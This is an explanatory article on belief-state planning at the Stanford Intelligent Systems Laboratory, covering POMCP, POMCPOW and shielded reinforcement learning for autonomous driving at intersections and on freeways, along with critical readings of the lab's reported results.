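# Belief-State Planning for Driving and Robots at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory

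## What is belief-state planning, and how did the lab first apply it to intersections?

Belief-state planning is a way for a machine to choose actions when it cannot observe everything relevant to the choice. The planner assigns a probability to each possible situation, updates those probabilities as sensor readings arrive, and picks the action with the best expected result across all the situations. A car waiting to turn at a junction without traffic lights faces this problem because its sensors can measure the other cars' positions and approximate speeds, but not whether a driver is about to brake.

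The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) came to driving from aviation. Its director, Mykel Kochenderfer, worked on aircraft collision avoidance at MIT Lincoln Laboratory before joining Stanford. That work led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres to pilots, according to *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026), an announcement from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI). Kochenderfer, an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics, still directs the lab and will also become co-director of the security centre on 1 January 2027.

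Two of Kochenderfer's doctoral students, Maxime Bouton and Zachary Sunberg, did much of the lab's work on driving. The Honda Research Institute supported Bouton's intersection study, and Kochenderfer's Stanford University profile lists him as director of the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research since 2018. Sunberg finished his thesis in 2018, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, and the University of Colorado Boulder's *Zachary Sunberg* page lists him as an assistant professor of aerospace engineering. Bouton left for industry. A conference speaker profile, *Maxime Bouton* (Bouton, 2021), gives Ericsson Research as Bouton's employer, and The Org's *Maxime Bouton*, a third-party staff listing, gives the position there as senior specialist.

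### From states to beliefs

The lab's models extend the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes repeated decisions with partly random outcomes. An MDP has a set of states S and a set of actions A. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a) scores each step, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

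An agent in an MDP always observes the state. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations O and a function Z(o | a, s′), the probability of observation o once action a has led to state s′, so that the whole model is the tuple (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ). All the agent has to go on is its starting belief and a history of past actions and observations. The belief b condenses that history into a probability distribution over states, and Bayes' rule updates it after each step:

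b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the world has changed since the last step. Z then weights each possible state by how likely the new observation would be in that state, and the ∝ sign means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

In this example, a planner starts with a belief of 0.5 that another driver is yielding. A yielding driver visibly brakes in a given step with probability 0.8, and a driver who is not yielding does so with probability 0.2. If the ego vehicle (the car that the planner controls) observes braking, the weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for yielding and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for not yielding, which rescale to a belief of 0.8 in yielding. A second observation of braking gives weights of 0.64 and 0.04, which raise the belief to about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the driver's intention stays fixed and that the two observations are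 independent evidence about it. If the driver has a 10% chance of switching intention between the two observations, the prediction step first lowers the belief from 0.8 to 0.74, and the second observation raises it only to about 0.92.

The value of a belief is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that belief onward under a given policy π:

V^π(b) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | b, π ]

A POMDP is therefore exactly equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, but the new problem is enormous. Ten other cars with two possible behaviours each give 1,024 combinations, even without counting positions and speeds. Exact solvers work only on small problems, so practical work depends on approximations.

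QMDP is one of the cheapest. It solves the problem as though the state were visible, which yields a value Q_MDP(s, a) for each action in each state, and then averages those values over the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

The averaging accounts for present uncertainty, but Q_MDP itself is computed as if the state will be known from the next step on. Suppose a building hides part of the crossing road. Creeping forward would reveal whether a car is coming, but QMDP gives no value to the better view, because under this assumption the ego vehicle will have that information at the next step whatever it does.

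### Searching from the current belief

Planners also differ in when they do their computing. An offline planner computes a policy for every belief before the car moves, so the car does little more than look up actions as it drives. An online planner starts from the current belief, looks ahead a limited distance, returns one action, and repeats the process after the next observation. It can ignore the vast number of situations that will never come up, but it must finish each search before the next decision is due.

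Monte Carlo tree search is the usual online method. It simulates many possible futures and stores them in a tree whose branches are actions and their outcomes. Each simulation runs down the existing tree, adds a node at the edge, continues from there with some simple default policy (the "rollout"), and passes the total reward back up the branches it used. Inside the tree, the usual selection rule takes the action with the largest value of

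Q(h, a) + c √( log N(h) / N(h, a) )

where h is the history that leads to the node, Q the average return so far, N(h) the number of visits to the node, and N(h, a) the number of times the search tried action a there. The second term is large for actions with few trials, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours them. Promising branches get most of the simulations, but no action drops out after one unlucky sample.

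David Silver and Joel Veness adapted the method to POMDPs in 2010 as Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP). Each simulation starts by drawing one complete state from the belief, so the driver may be yielding in one run and not in another. Each node represents a history of actions and observations rather than a state, so the search cannot use information the car would not have. Over many runs, the average return at a node reflects the mix of states that could have produced its history. Because later observations distinguish between those states, POMCP can assign value to an action that only improves the car's view.

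*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, 2025) compared planners that advise a human driver to "stop", "yield" or "go" at 60 simulated four-way junctions. QMDP picked the correct manoeuvre more often than POMCP (78.3% against 73.8%) but avoided collisions less often. QMDP was collision-free in 93.3% of runs, and POMCP in about 97.5% according to the text or 98.9% according to the results table. These figures are preliminary, and the safety gap is three or four collisions over 60 scenarios, so they are only weak evidence that POMCP's extra computation improves safety.

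### The 2017 T-junction study

*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses POMCP to control a car stopped at a T-junction without signals. The car has to turn right or left onto a main road with traffic in both directions. A higher-level planner supplies the path, so POMCP only chooses the car's acceleration, every 0.25 s, from four options: brake at 4 m/s², brake at 2 m/s², hold speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s².

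The state includes the position, heading, speed and acceleration of every car. It also includes an internal state for each of the other drivers, which is hidden, so the planner must infer it from the car's motion. The internal state is the motion model the driver is currently following, either constant velocity or constant acceleration (negative for braking), and a driver may switch between the two at any step. The ego vehicle has an unobstructed view of the other cars, but its measurements of their positions and speeds are noisy, and it cannot measure their accelerations.

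An interacting multiple model filter updates the belief. It runs two Kalman filters for each car, one per motion model, and each tracks the car as a best estimate with a Gaussian spread around it. At each step, the algorithm mixes the two previous estimates, updates each filter with the new measurement, recalculates each model's probability, and combines the results. When a car begins to slow, the constant-acceleration model fits its motion better, so that model's probability rises.

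From this belief, POMCP ran 2,000 simulations per decision, to a depth of 15 steps, or 3.75 s. Because positions and speeds are continuous, two random samples almost never coincide, so every simulation would start a new branch and the tree would never grow past its first level. Bouton and colleagues prevented this with progressive widening, which adds a new successor state only while the number already stored is below k·N^α, where N is the number of times that action has been tried. With their settings of k = 4 and α = 0.2, an action tried 2,000 times keeps about 18 successors, which later simulations revisit. Continuous observations cause another problem, which Sunberg's solver POMCPOW addresses.

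The other traffic came from SUMO, a traffic simulator whose drivers react to one another. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The planner's own model assumed that each car moved by one of the two simple motion laws, regardless of what the ego vehicle did. The mismatch was deliberate, to test how well the method works with a wrong model, since any model of real drivers will be wrong somewhere.

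### What the rewards imply

The reward for completing the crossing was 100 and the penalty for a collision 2,000. Each step cost about 5, with acceleration very slightly cheaper than braking so as to favour forward motion. These numbers fix an exchange rate between time and risk. Suppose that going now carries a collision probability p, and that waiting a single step would remove the risk entirely. Leaving out discounting and the costs common to both choices, going now is better only if

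100(1 − p) − 2000p > 100 − 5

which gives p < 5/2100, or about 0.24%. If the road takes a full second to clear, the wait costs 20 and the acceptable risk rises to about 0.95%. So a collision is very expensive under this reward function, but nothing forbids it.

The search only approximates the rewards that the sum describes. If 2,000 simulations are spread evenly over four accelerations, each gets about 500, and a risk of 0.24% would produce roughly one simulated collision per action. Estimates of such small risks will therefore be noisy. If the short horizon also caps the rollouts, the reward of 100 is out of reach at the start of a ten-second manoeuvre, and the search must rely on the small discount for accelerating to get the car moving.

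### What the thousand runs found

Bouton and colleagues compared POMCP with a simple time-to-collision rule. The rule divides each approaching car's distance by its speed to estimate when that car will arrive in front of the ego vehicle, and starts the crossing once the estimated time has stayed above a threshold for two consecutive checks. They set the threshold at 4.5 s after testing a range of values in the same simulator to find one that gave no collisions in a thousand runs. POMCP used the same rule for its rollouts, so the experiment measures how much the search adds to it.

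In the abstract the authors write that their policy "outperforms a threshold-based heuristic strategy" on several measures of safety and efficiency. These are the averages over 1,000 runs of each turn, at a traffic density of 0.2 (the probability that a car comes through in a given second):

| | Right turn, POMCP | Right turn, rule | Left turn, POMCP | Left turn, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cross | 10.65 s | 10.73 s | 10.37 s | 10.77 s |
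| Collisions | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Successful crossings | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Time with traffic braking | 0.37 s | 0.12 s | 0.38 s | 0.19 s |
| Time with a car stopped | 0.031 s | 0.001 s | 0.129 s | 0.001 s |

On right turns, the planner was 0.08 s faster but made other drivers brake for about three times as long. On left turns, it was 0.4 s faster but worse on every other measure, with two collisions and eight timeouts where the other method had none. The difference in collisions is too small to rank the methods on safety, since a policy with a true collision rate of 0.3% would still complete a thousand runs without a collision about one time in twenty. The difference in total failed crossings, ten against none, is less likely to be due to chance. A policy of random accelerations collided in 9.8% of right turns and 75.7% of left turns, which gives some idea of how much harder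 the left turn is.

The evidence for the planner comes from two wider tests, both of right turns. The first compared collision rate with crossing time as POMCP's cost per action and the rule's threshold varied. POMCP had a clearly better trade-off, since crossing faster raised its collision rate less than it raised the rule's. The second test increased the traffic density. Neither method had a collision, POMCP succeeded at least as often as the rule up to a density of 0.7, and it crossed faster at every density, by as much as 6.12 s at a density of 0.5. The table of light-traffic runs does not show this advantage. Nor does the advantage extend to left turns, where the only published comparison favours the rule on safety.

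Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that the extra braking comes from the rewards, which penalize the ego vehicle for every step it takes but not for inconveniencing others, so the planner enters the junction readily. Adding a penalty for making others brake would be the obvious fix, though it would presumably slow the ego vehicle.

The researchers attributed the left-turn collisions to the mismatch between the planner's model and the simulator. Ten steps (2.5 s) ahead, the predicted position of another car was off by 2.15 m on average, about half a car's length. With errors that large, the search can miss a sudden change of manoeuvre. The researchers believed a better model and state estimator could eliminate these collisions, but left that to future work. Their explanation is plausible, but noisy estimates of small risks may also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the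 two causes.

### What later planners changed

Later intersection work has moved toward better hidden variables and more realistic traffic. In *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024) kept the basic arrangement of 2017, a tree search that picks accelerations along a fixed path. Their planner infers each driver's intended route. A map supplies every feasible path through the junction, so three numbers describe a car: its intended path, its distance along that path, and its speed. The planner can therefore predict different futures for two cars with identical motion when one is about to turn off, which the 2017 motion models could not do.

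A particle filter represents the belief as a set of sampled states. The solver, Adaptive Belief Tree, keeps the relevant part of its tree after each observation, whereas the 2017 planner recomputed its action at every step. Kollarčík and Hanzálek tested the method on aerial recordings of real vehicles at two intersections with different layouts, and report that it could plan collision-free trajectories there. This is stronger evidence than a test against simulated drivers, although the ego vehicle was still simulated.

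*Vec-QMDP* (2026) takes its belief from a learned predictor, which proposes several complete future trajectories for the surrounding traffic. The planner chooses among nine manoeuvres (three candidate paths, each with three sideways offsets) in steps of 2 s over a horizon of 8 s. It returns to the QMDP approximation because this gives the mathematical basis for running the computation in parallel, fast enough for real-time driving. The drawback, as described earlier, is that the planner gives no value to actions that would reveal what another driver intends.

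## How does POMCPOW plan under uncertainty, and what did it gain on the freeway?

The T-junction planner of 2017 used progressive widening to limit branching in its search tree, but a search limited this way can still assign no value to information. In *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) explained why and proposed POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening), a solver that avoids the problem. They later tested it on a car that must move across four lanes of freeway traffic.

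### Why widening alone fails

Continuous observations cause the same problem for POMCP as continuous states. A reading such as a distance never repeats exactly, so without a limit on branches the tree stays one layer deep. The cap of kN^α branches works here too. With k = 4.5 and α = 0.1, the settings in the later freeway study, an action has at most about 9 observation branches after 1,000 visits, and further simulations reuse those. The "double" in double progressive widening (DPW) refers to a similar cap on actions. Continuous actions need this cap because the selection rule always picks an untried action if one is available, so it would otherwise never try one twice.

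POMCP with this change, called POMCP-DPW, builds deep trees, but from the second step on it plans as if the driver's type were known, which is the assumption behind QMDP. Suppose a simulation with an aggressive driver produces a speed reading of 31.42 m/s, and the search stores that reading as a branch. No other simulation will generate exactly the same reading, so the branch holds a single particle, the state with the aggressive driver. A later simulation that started with a timid driver may reuse the branch, but it must then continue from the stored state.

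Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a modified POMCP-DPW does converge to the QMDP value. After n simulations to a maximum depth d, its estimate Q̂ satisfies

|Q̂(b, a) − Q_MDP(b, a)| ≤ C / n^(1/(10d − 7))

for some constant C, with a probability that rises quickly towards 1 as n grows. The theorem requires continuous states and observations, a finite observation density, and a regular chance of sampling near-optimal actions. The proof uses the single particles directly. If each node below the root holds one state, the node is just another name for that state, and the algorithm matches, step for step, a known tree search for fully observable problems. Other researchers had already proved that this search converges.

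More computing time therefore brings the search closer to the wrong answer whenever information is worth gathering. The bound is little guide to how fast this happens, though. At a depth of 10 the exponent is 1/93, so a million times more simulations would shrink the bound by only about 14%. The theorem also does not cover the unmodified algorithm, for which the evidence is experimental.

### How POMCPOW weights its particles

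POMCPOW keeps the widening but lets each observation branch collect many states, weighted by how well they explain the observation. One simulation runs as follows:

1. Draw a state s from the current belief and choose an action a with the usual selection rule.
2. Simulate one step, which gives a new state s′, an observation o and a reward.
3. If the action has room for another branch, keep o. Otherwise discard it and pick one of the stored observations at random.
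4. Add s′ to the belief at the chosen observation's node, with weight Z(o | s, a, s′), the density of that observation if s′ were the true state.
5. If the node is new, estimate its value with a rollout from s′. If it is not, draw a state from the node's weighted collection, recompute the reward for that state, and carry on from there with another action.
6. At the end, pass the total reward back up the branches.

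The fourth step matters most because, once the observation branches reach their limit, the planner adds s′ to a node whose observation s′ did not generate. The weight corrects for this mismatch.

The Light Dark benchmark gives a small example. An agent on a number line has to stop at 0, but it can locate itself accurately only near 10, because its position reading has a standard deviation of |s − 10|. Suppose a node holds the observation 9, and two simulated states have reached it, one at position 8 and one at position 11. The noise is 2 at the first position and 1 at the second. Leaving out a common factor, the normal density gives

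position 8: (1/2) · exp(−1² / (2 · 2²)) ≈ 0.441

position 11: (1/1) · exp(−2² / (2 · 1²)) ≈ 0.135

which rescale to weights of about 0.77 and 0.23. Later simulations through this node start from 8 roughly three times in four and from 11 otherwise, so a plan that works only at 8 gets a poor average. Under POMCP-DPW the node would hold whichever state happened to generate the 9, with no doubt attached.

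Beliefs in a POMCPOW tree gain particles as the search visits them, so most particles go to situations that a good policy is likely to reach. The related algorithm PFT-DPW (particle filter trees with double progressive widening) instead creates each node by running a particle filter on m particles, and its simulations move from belief to belief. PFT-DPW is simpler and can handle rewards that depend on the belief itself, such as a reward for being certain. However, the user must choose m in advance. Too few particles miss important states and too many slow the search, although 20 worked well in all of the problems Sunberg and Kochenderfer tried.

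Both algorithms need an explicit observation model, which means they must be able to calculate how likely a given observation is in a given state. POMCP needs only a simulator that produces observations. Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that an ordinary particle filter has the same requirement, and that an approximate model may be good enough. This seems fair for robots that already run such a filter, but the requirement is harder to meet when the observation is a camera image.

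### Where the weighting helped

The benchmark tests gave every solver 1 second of computing per step. DESPOT, the main rival, is an online solver that searches a small fixed set of random scenarios and uses upper and lower bounds to decide where to look. "Discretised" means that the solver planned with observations (and, in Van der Pol Tag, actions) sorted into bins. Higher average rewards are better:

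| | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Van der Pol Tag | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 29.3 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
| POMCP-DPW | −7.3 | 28.3 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | – | – |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | – | 36.0 |
| POMCP, discretised | 61.1 | 28.0 | 14.7 | – |
| DESPOT, discretised | 54.2 | 27.4 | 14.3 | – |

In Light Dark, the reward is 100 for stopping at 0, −100 for stopping anywhere else, and −1 for each step. POMCPOW follows the sensible plan of going to the light to get an accurate position reading, then returning to 0. POMCP-DPW heads straight for 0, where the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and never locates itself accurately enough to stop with confidence. POMCP-DPW scores close to QMDP here and in Sub Hunt, as expected from the theorem.

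Sub Hunt involves a similar choice. A submarine can find its target at any range with active sonar, but the ping alerts the target and cuts the chance of a hit to 60%. Only the two solvers with weighted particles did much better than QMDP. The same two solvers again did best in Van der Pol Tag, where an accurate look at a moving target carries a 5-point penalty.

Plain POMCP with discretised observations beat both new algorithms in Light Dark. Each observation there is a single position reading, which is easy to sort into bins, though the result depended heavily on the bin size. In Sub Hunt, each observation consists of eight sonar returns, and no bin size worked.

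On the lane-change task, the closest of the tasks to driving, DESPOT scored 36.0 and POMCPOW scored 30.9. A car learns about other drivers just by watching them, so it doesn't need to act just to gather information, and searching deeper helps more than representing the belief in more detail. POMCPOW and POMCP-DPW differed by only 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.9 on each score, so weighted particles made no clear difference on this task.

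### Three lane changes in a kilometre

The first freeway experiment used POMCP-DPW, before the theorem had shown that algorithm's limits. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) set out to estimate how much a car could gain from understanding the drivers around it, before anyone built such a system. They compared a planner that treated every driver as "normal" with one given each driver's true parameters, running 500 simulations per setting. At an average of 0.5 hard-braking events per run, the planner with the true parameters reached the far lane 9.0 s sooner, cutting the time by 50%. When the drivers' traits were unrelated to one another, POMCP-DPW closed about half of that gap.

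Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, repeated the study with POMCPOW and a stricter goal. The ego vehicle starts in the rightmost of four lanes and must reach the leftmost within 1,000 m. The simulation allows up to ten vehicles on the stretch of road around it and advances in steps of 0.75 s. The ego vehicle observes every position and speed exactly, but not the eight parameters that govern each driver's behavior, which include desired speed, following gap and politeness. Timid drivers want to travel at 27.8 m/s with a gap of 2 s, while aggressive drivers want 38.9 m/s and a gap of 1 s.

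A particle filter infers these numbers by comparing each car's observed speed with the speed that each particle predicted, and it heavily penalises particles that got a lane change wrong. The five planners all use tree search with double progressive widening, and differ in what they do about the hidden numbers:

- The "normal" planner gives every driver the same average parameters.
- The naive MDP planner treats each driver's parameters as fresh random noise at every step, so there is nothing to learn.
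- The mean-state planner runs the filter, then plans as if the average of the belief were the truth.
- QMDP plans over the whole belief but assumes that the parameters will be known after one step.
- POMCPOW carries the uncertainty down the tree.

An all-knowing planner again provides an upper bound on performance. The reward is 1 for reaching the lane in time, minus a penalty λ for each step in which any vehicle brakes harder than 4 m/s² and another λ for each step in which any vehicle drops below 15 m/s. Varying λ from 0.5 to 8 produces a curve of success against safety for each planner, with 5,000 simulations per point. The penalty discourages unsafe events but doesn't limit how many occur, a problem that later constrained versions of POMCPOW address.

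Compared with the two planners that do not infer driver types, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. The "normal" planner often reached the lane but caused many violations. The naive planner was safe but overly cautious, and succeeded in at most 80% of runs.

Whether POMCPOW also beat QMDP depended on how correlated the driver traits were. Cars spend most of their time near their desired speed, so that speed is easy to infer, while the other traits show up mainly when a driver has to react to something. When a single "aggressiveness" score determined all eight traits, the desired speed revealed the others. The mean-state planner, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the upper bound, and POMCPOW had no real lead. When the traits were independent, much about each driver stayed uncertain. QMDP then did clearly better than the mean-state planner,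 and POMCPOW did clearly better than QMDP, but all three fell well short of the bound.

So the case for the more elaborate planner depends partly on how closely these traits are correlated in real drivers, which neither study measured. If people who drive fast also follow closely and refuse to give way, a filter and a simple planner will do nearly as well. The comparison also left out DESPOT, which had performed best on the similar benchmark task. That was reasonable for an experiment meant to isolate the value of modelling uncertainty, but it makes the freeway results stronger evidence for inferring driver types than for choosing POMCPOW as the solver.

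### What "unsafe" means in this simulation

No car can crash in either freeway study. Before each decision, the software calculates the highest acceleration that would still let the ego vehicle stop in time if the car ahead braked to a standstill at the physical limit of 8 m/s². It removes every action with a higher acceleration and every lane change that would lead to a crash, and it always leaves a braking action available. The formulas that control the other cars also prevent collisions, and the simulator scales down random noise that would make a crash unavoidable.

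Sunberg and Kochenderfer defend this by saying that a real car would probably have a separate crash-prevention system beneath the planner, and that they found no suitable model of how people behave just before a collision. Both reasons are sensible, but the halving applies to hard braking and very slow driving, and we can't tell from the experiment how many collisions the planner would prevent.

The planner also had the right formulas for the other drivers, unlike the T-junction planner, which used a deliberately wrong model. The robustness tests changed only the parameters. In one test, the variation among drivers was between 0.2 and 2 times what the planner assumed. Performance fell considerably when drivers varied more than expected but hardly fell when they varied less, so it is safer for a planner to assume a wide range of driving styles. A wrong assumption about how the drivers' traits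 correlate did not cause an abrupt drop in performance.

None of these tests covers drivers who follow an entirely different rule. The paper identifies the driver models as the study's main weakness, because other researchers developed them to reproduce large-scale traffic flow and because the models leave out intentions that change from moment to moment.

### Convergence theory and later solvers

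The POMCPOW paper showed why competing algorithms fail, but it did not prove that POMCPOW works. A full proof would have to show that the particle weighting is sound and that the search concentrates on the right branches. Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019) supplied the first part in *Sparse tree search optimality guarantees in POMDPs with continuous observation spaces*. Their algorithm, POWSS, uses the same kind of weighting but expands every branch of a limited tree, and they proved that its values come arbitrarily close to optimal as the number of particles grows. Because it expands every branch, POWSS is practical only for toy problems.

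The proof also assumes a finite set of actions, a fixed horizon and some noise in the observations. The freeway model does not meet the last condition, since the car observes positions and speeds exactly. Lim and colleagues believe simple changes would extend the proof to exact observations, but they did not work them out.

Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) later proved a more general result in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*. They replaced each belief with a set of C weighted particles and treated that set as the state of an ordinary MDP. They showed that the optimal values of this MDP and the original POMDP are close with probability at least 1 − O(C^D exp(−tC)), where D is the planning depth and t depends on the problem and the accuracy required. The size of the state and observation spaces does not appear directly in this bound, but it can still affect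 t, which shrinks when a few particles have most of the weight.

Any sampling-based MDP algorithm with a guarantee can therefore plan over particle sets and keep that guarantee, with roughly C times the computation per simulated step. This includes Sparse-PFT, an algorithm closely related to PFT-DPW with a fixed number of particles and branches. It does not include POMCPOW, because POMCPOW's particle sets keep growing during the search. In *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach for a robot planner that uses double progressive widening. They extended the 2019 proof to continuous actions, but again for a simplified version of the algorithm they ran.

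Newer solvers have beaten POMCPOW on some problems. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a solver that computes a complete policy in advance by merging similar beliefs into a graph. On a version of Light Dark, it scored 3.74 after up to an hour of preparation, while POMCPOW scored 3.29 with 3 s of planning per step. It did worse in Laser Tag, where a robot chases a target using eight noisy distance readings, scoring −19.42 to POMCPOW's −9.46. An offline policy has to group possible observations beforehand, and this probably worked poorly with eight dimensions, much as binning did in Sub Hunt.

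Sunberg's own group has tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires. In *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that searches a building for victims while mapping it. Their planner, RB-POMCPOW, samples only the robot's path. Each particle also stores a Gaussian for the position of each landmark and the probability that a victim is there. While planning, RB-POMCPOW averages over these distributions using a few chosen points instead of random samples.

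The simplest setting of RB-POMCPOW, with 50 particles and 100 tree iterations, earned about as much reward as POMCPOW did with 10,000 particles and 1,500 iterations. Each particle and iteration takes more computation in RB-POMCPOW, but it also did better than POMCPOW at similar computing times. RB-POMCPOW needs a state that splits into a sampled part and a part with a tractable formula. Landmarks allow this split, but maps made of occupied and empty grid cells are much harder, because a single laser beam depends on every cell it crosses and the number of combinations to average over grows exponentially.

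## How did the lab keep a learned driving policy within safety limits?

The T-junction and freeway planners searched for each action while the car was driving. Maxime Bouton's next projects moved most of that work into training. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from the rewards for its actions. Bouton used deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The trained network picks actions almost instantly, but only the collision penalty in the reward discourages it from crashing. In *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton (2018) named the lack of safety guarantees as an open problem and suggested tools from formal methods, the field of proving properties of systems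 mathematically.

### A model checker in front of the learner

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, put a model checker in front of the learner. A model checker computes, from a model, the probability that a stated property will hold. Engineers write the property in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. For a left turn at an intersection without signals, the specification was

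¬collision U goal

or "no collision until the car reaches the goal", a point 20 m past the intersection. A car that never gets there also fails.

For each state and action, the checker computes P(s, a), the highest probability of meeting the specification that any policy could achieve after taking a in s. It sets P to 1 in goal states and 0 everywhere else, then repeats the update

P(s, a) ← Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ P(s′, a′)

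until the values settle. Goal states stay at 1 and collision states at 0. The first pass gives credit to actions that can reach the goal in one step, the second to those that can reach it in two, and so on. This is value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, with the probability of success in place of the reward.

In the second step, learning, the learner may choose only actions with P(s, a) > λ in each state. Here λ is a probability threshold, which Bouton and colleagues set to 0.9999; in the freeway study it was a penalty weight. If no action qualifies, the car takes the action with the highest P(s, a). This filter, or mask, applies during training and afterwards, so the reward only needs to encourage speed.

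The checker needs a finite list of states. The researchers divided positions into 2 m steps and speeds into steps of 2 m/s for cars and 1 m/s for pedestrians, and interpolated between grid points. That gave 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for another car and 145 for a pedestrian. These numbers multiply when all three are combined, so the researchers solved the one-car and one-pedestrian problems separately and allowed only the actions that passed in both. If no action passed both, the car braked hard, which they considered always safe in this setting.

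The intersection of the two sets is only an approximation. An action may pass the car test because the ego vehicle could then accelerate out of the way, and pass the pedestrian test because it could then brake, but the vehicle can't do both.

Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per policy. Each cell gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps to the goal:

| | One pedestrian | One car | Car and pedestrian |
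|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 | 2.18%, 26.6 | 3.62%, 42.1 |
| Plain learning | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0.96%, 22.2 |
| Learning with the mask | 0.00%, 17.2 | 0.00%, 22.4 | 0.00%, 28.5 |
| Random allowed actions | 0.00%, 77.1 | 0.00%, 76.3 | 0.00%, 87.3 |

The last row shows that the mask keeps the car safe, since even random choices among the allowed actions never led to a collision. Learning to choose among those actions makes the car about three times as fast. With both a car and a pedestrian, the masked policy took about 28% more steps than plain learning. With only a pedestrian, it was faster as well as safer, perhaps because it did not have to learn what to avoid.

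Raising the collision penalty did not make plain learning equally safe. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1.5 produced the safest policy that was still reasonably quick. At a penalty of 5, the car did not move.

### What zero collisions can confirm

As with the thousand runs at the T-junction, the absence of collisions only sets an upper limit on the collision rate. For 10,000 runs, that limit is about 0.03% at 95% confidence, while the specification allows 0.01%. Confirming the required 0.9999 probability of avoiding a collision would take about 30,000 runs without one. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions, but they overstate the results for random allowed actions by calling them an "empirical proof" that the approach satisfies the specification.

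The calculated probabilities also depend on the model of the other road users. The researchers write that this model must be conservative for the result to hold on a real road, and that a stricter threshold can make up for errors from the grid. Neither change fixes a more basic problem with the threshold.

### How small risks add up

Restricting the learner to acceptable actions does not transfer the safety guarantee to the trained policy, even with a perfect model, although Bouton and colleagues conclude that it does. P(s, a) is the probability of success if the car takes action a once and then behaves as safely as possible. The learned policy may instead choose another action at the next step that only just meets the safety threshold.

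An example that is not in the paper shows the gap. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction where going is always perfectly safe, but each step of waiting carries a 0.00005 risk that another car will hit it. After one wait the safest plan is to go, so P for waiting is 0.99995, which passes the threshold of 0.9999. Waiting passes at every later step for the same reason. A policy that waits 100 times and then goes will succeed with probability 0.99995¹⁰⁰, or about 99.5%. Although every action passed, the policy's failure rate is about fifty times the 0.01% that λ seems to allow.

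A learner rewarded for speed would not wait here. But if the faster action is usually slightly riskier, the same reward encourages the learner to use its full risk allowance at every step.

The mask does give a weaker guarantee. An allowed action can lower the best achievable probability of success by at most 1 − λ, and the fallback action does not lower it at all. If every run eventually ends, adding up these losses gives

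failure probability ≤ unavoidable risk at the start + (1 − λ) × expected number of steps

For the one-car problem, which takes 22.4 steps on average, the second term is about 0.22%. The 10,000 clean runs suggest a rate below 0.03%, so they are better evidence of safety in that simulator than any guarantee from the mask.

The abstract of Bouton's doctoral thesis, *Safe and scalable planning under uncertainty for autonomous driving* (2020), is worded more carefully. It describes the masked learner as having "safety constraints" and uses "probabilistic safety guarantees" for a separate method for partially observable problems.

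Later work on shielding, the general term for filters that block unsafe actions, acknowledges this problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a shield without memory ignores the risk the agent has already taken. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows actions that can still meet the threshold "when ignoring past risk". Some shields instead use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the best one available. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains, this always leaves at least one action, so the shield needs no fallback, but risk can still accumulate.

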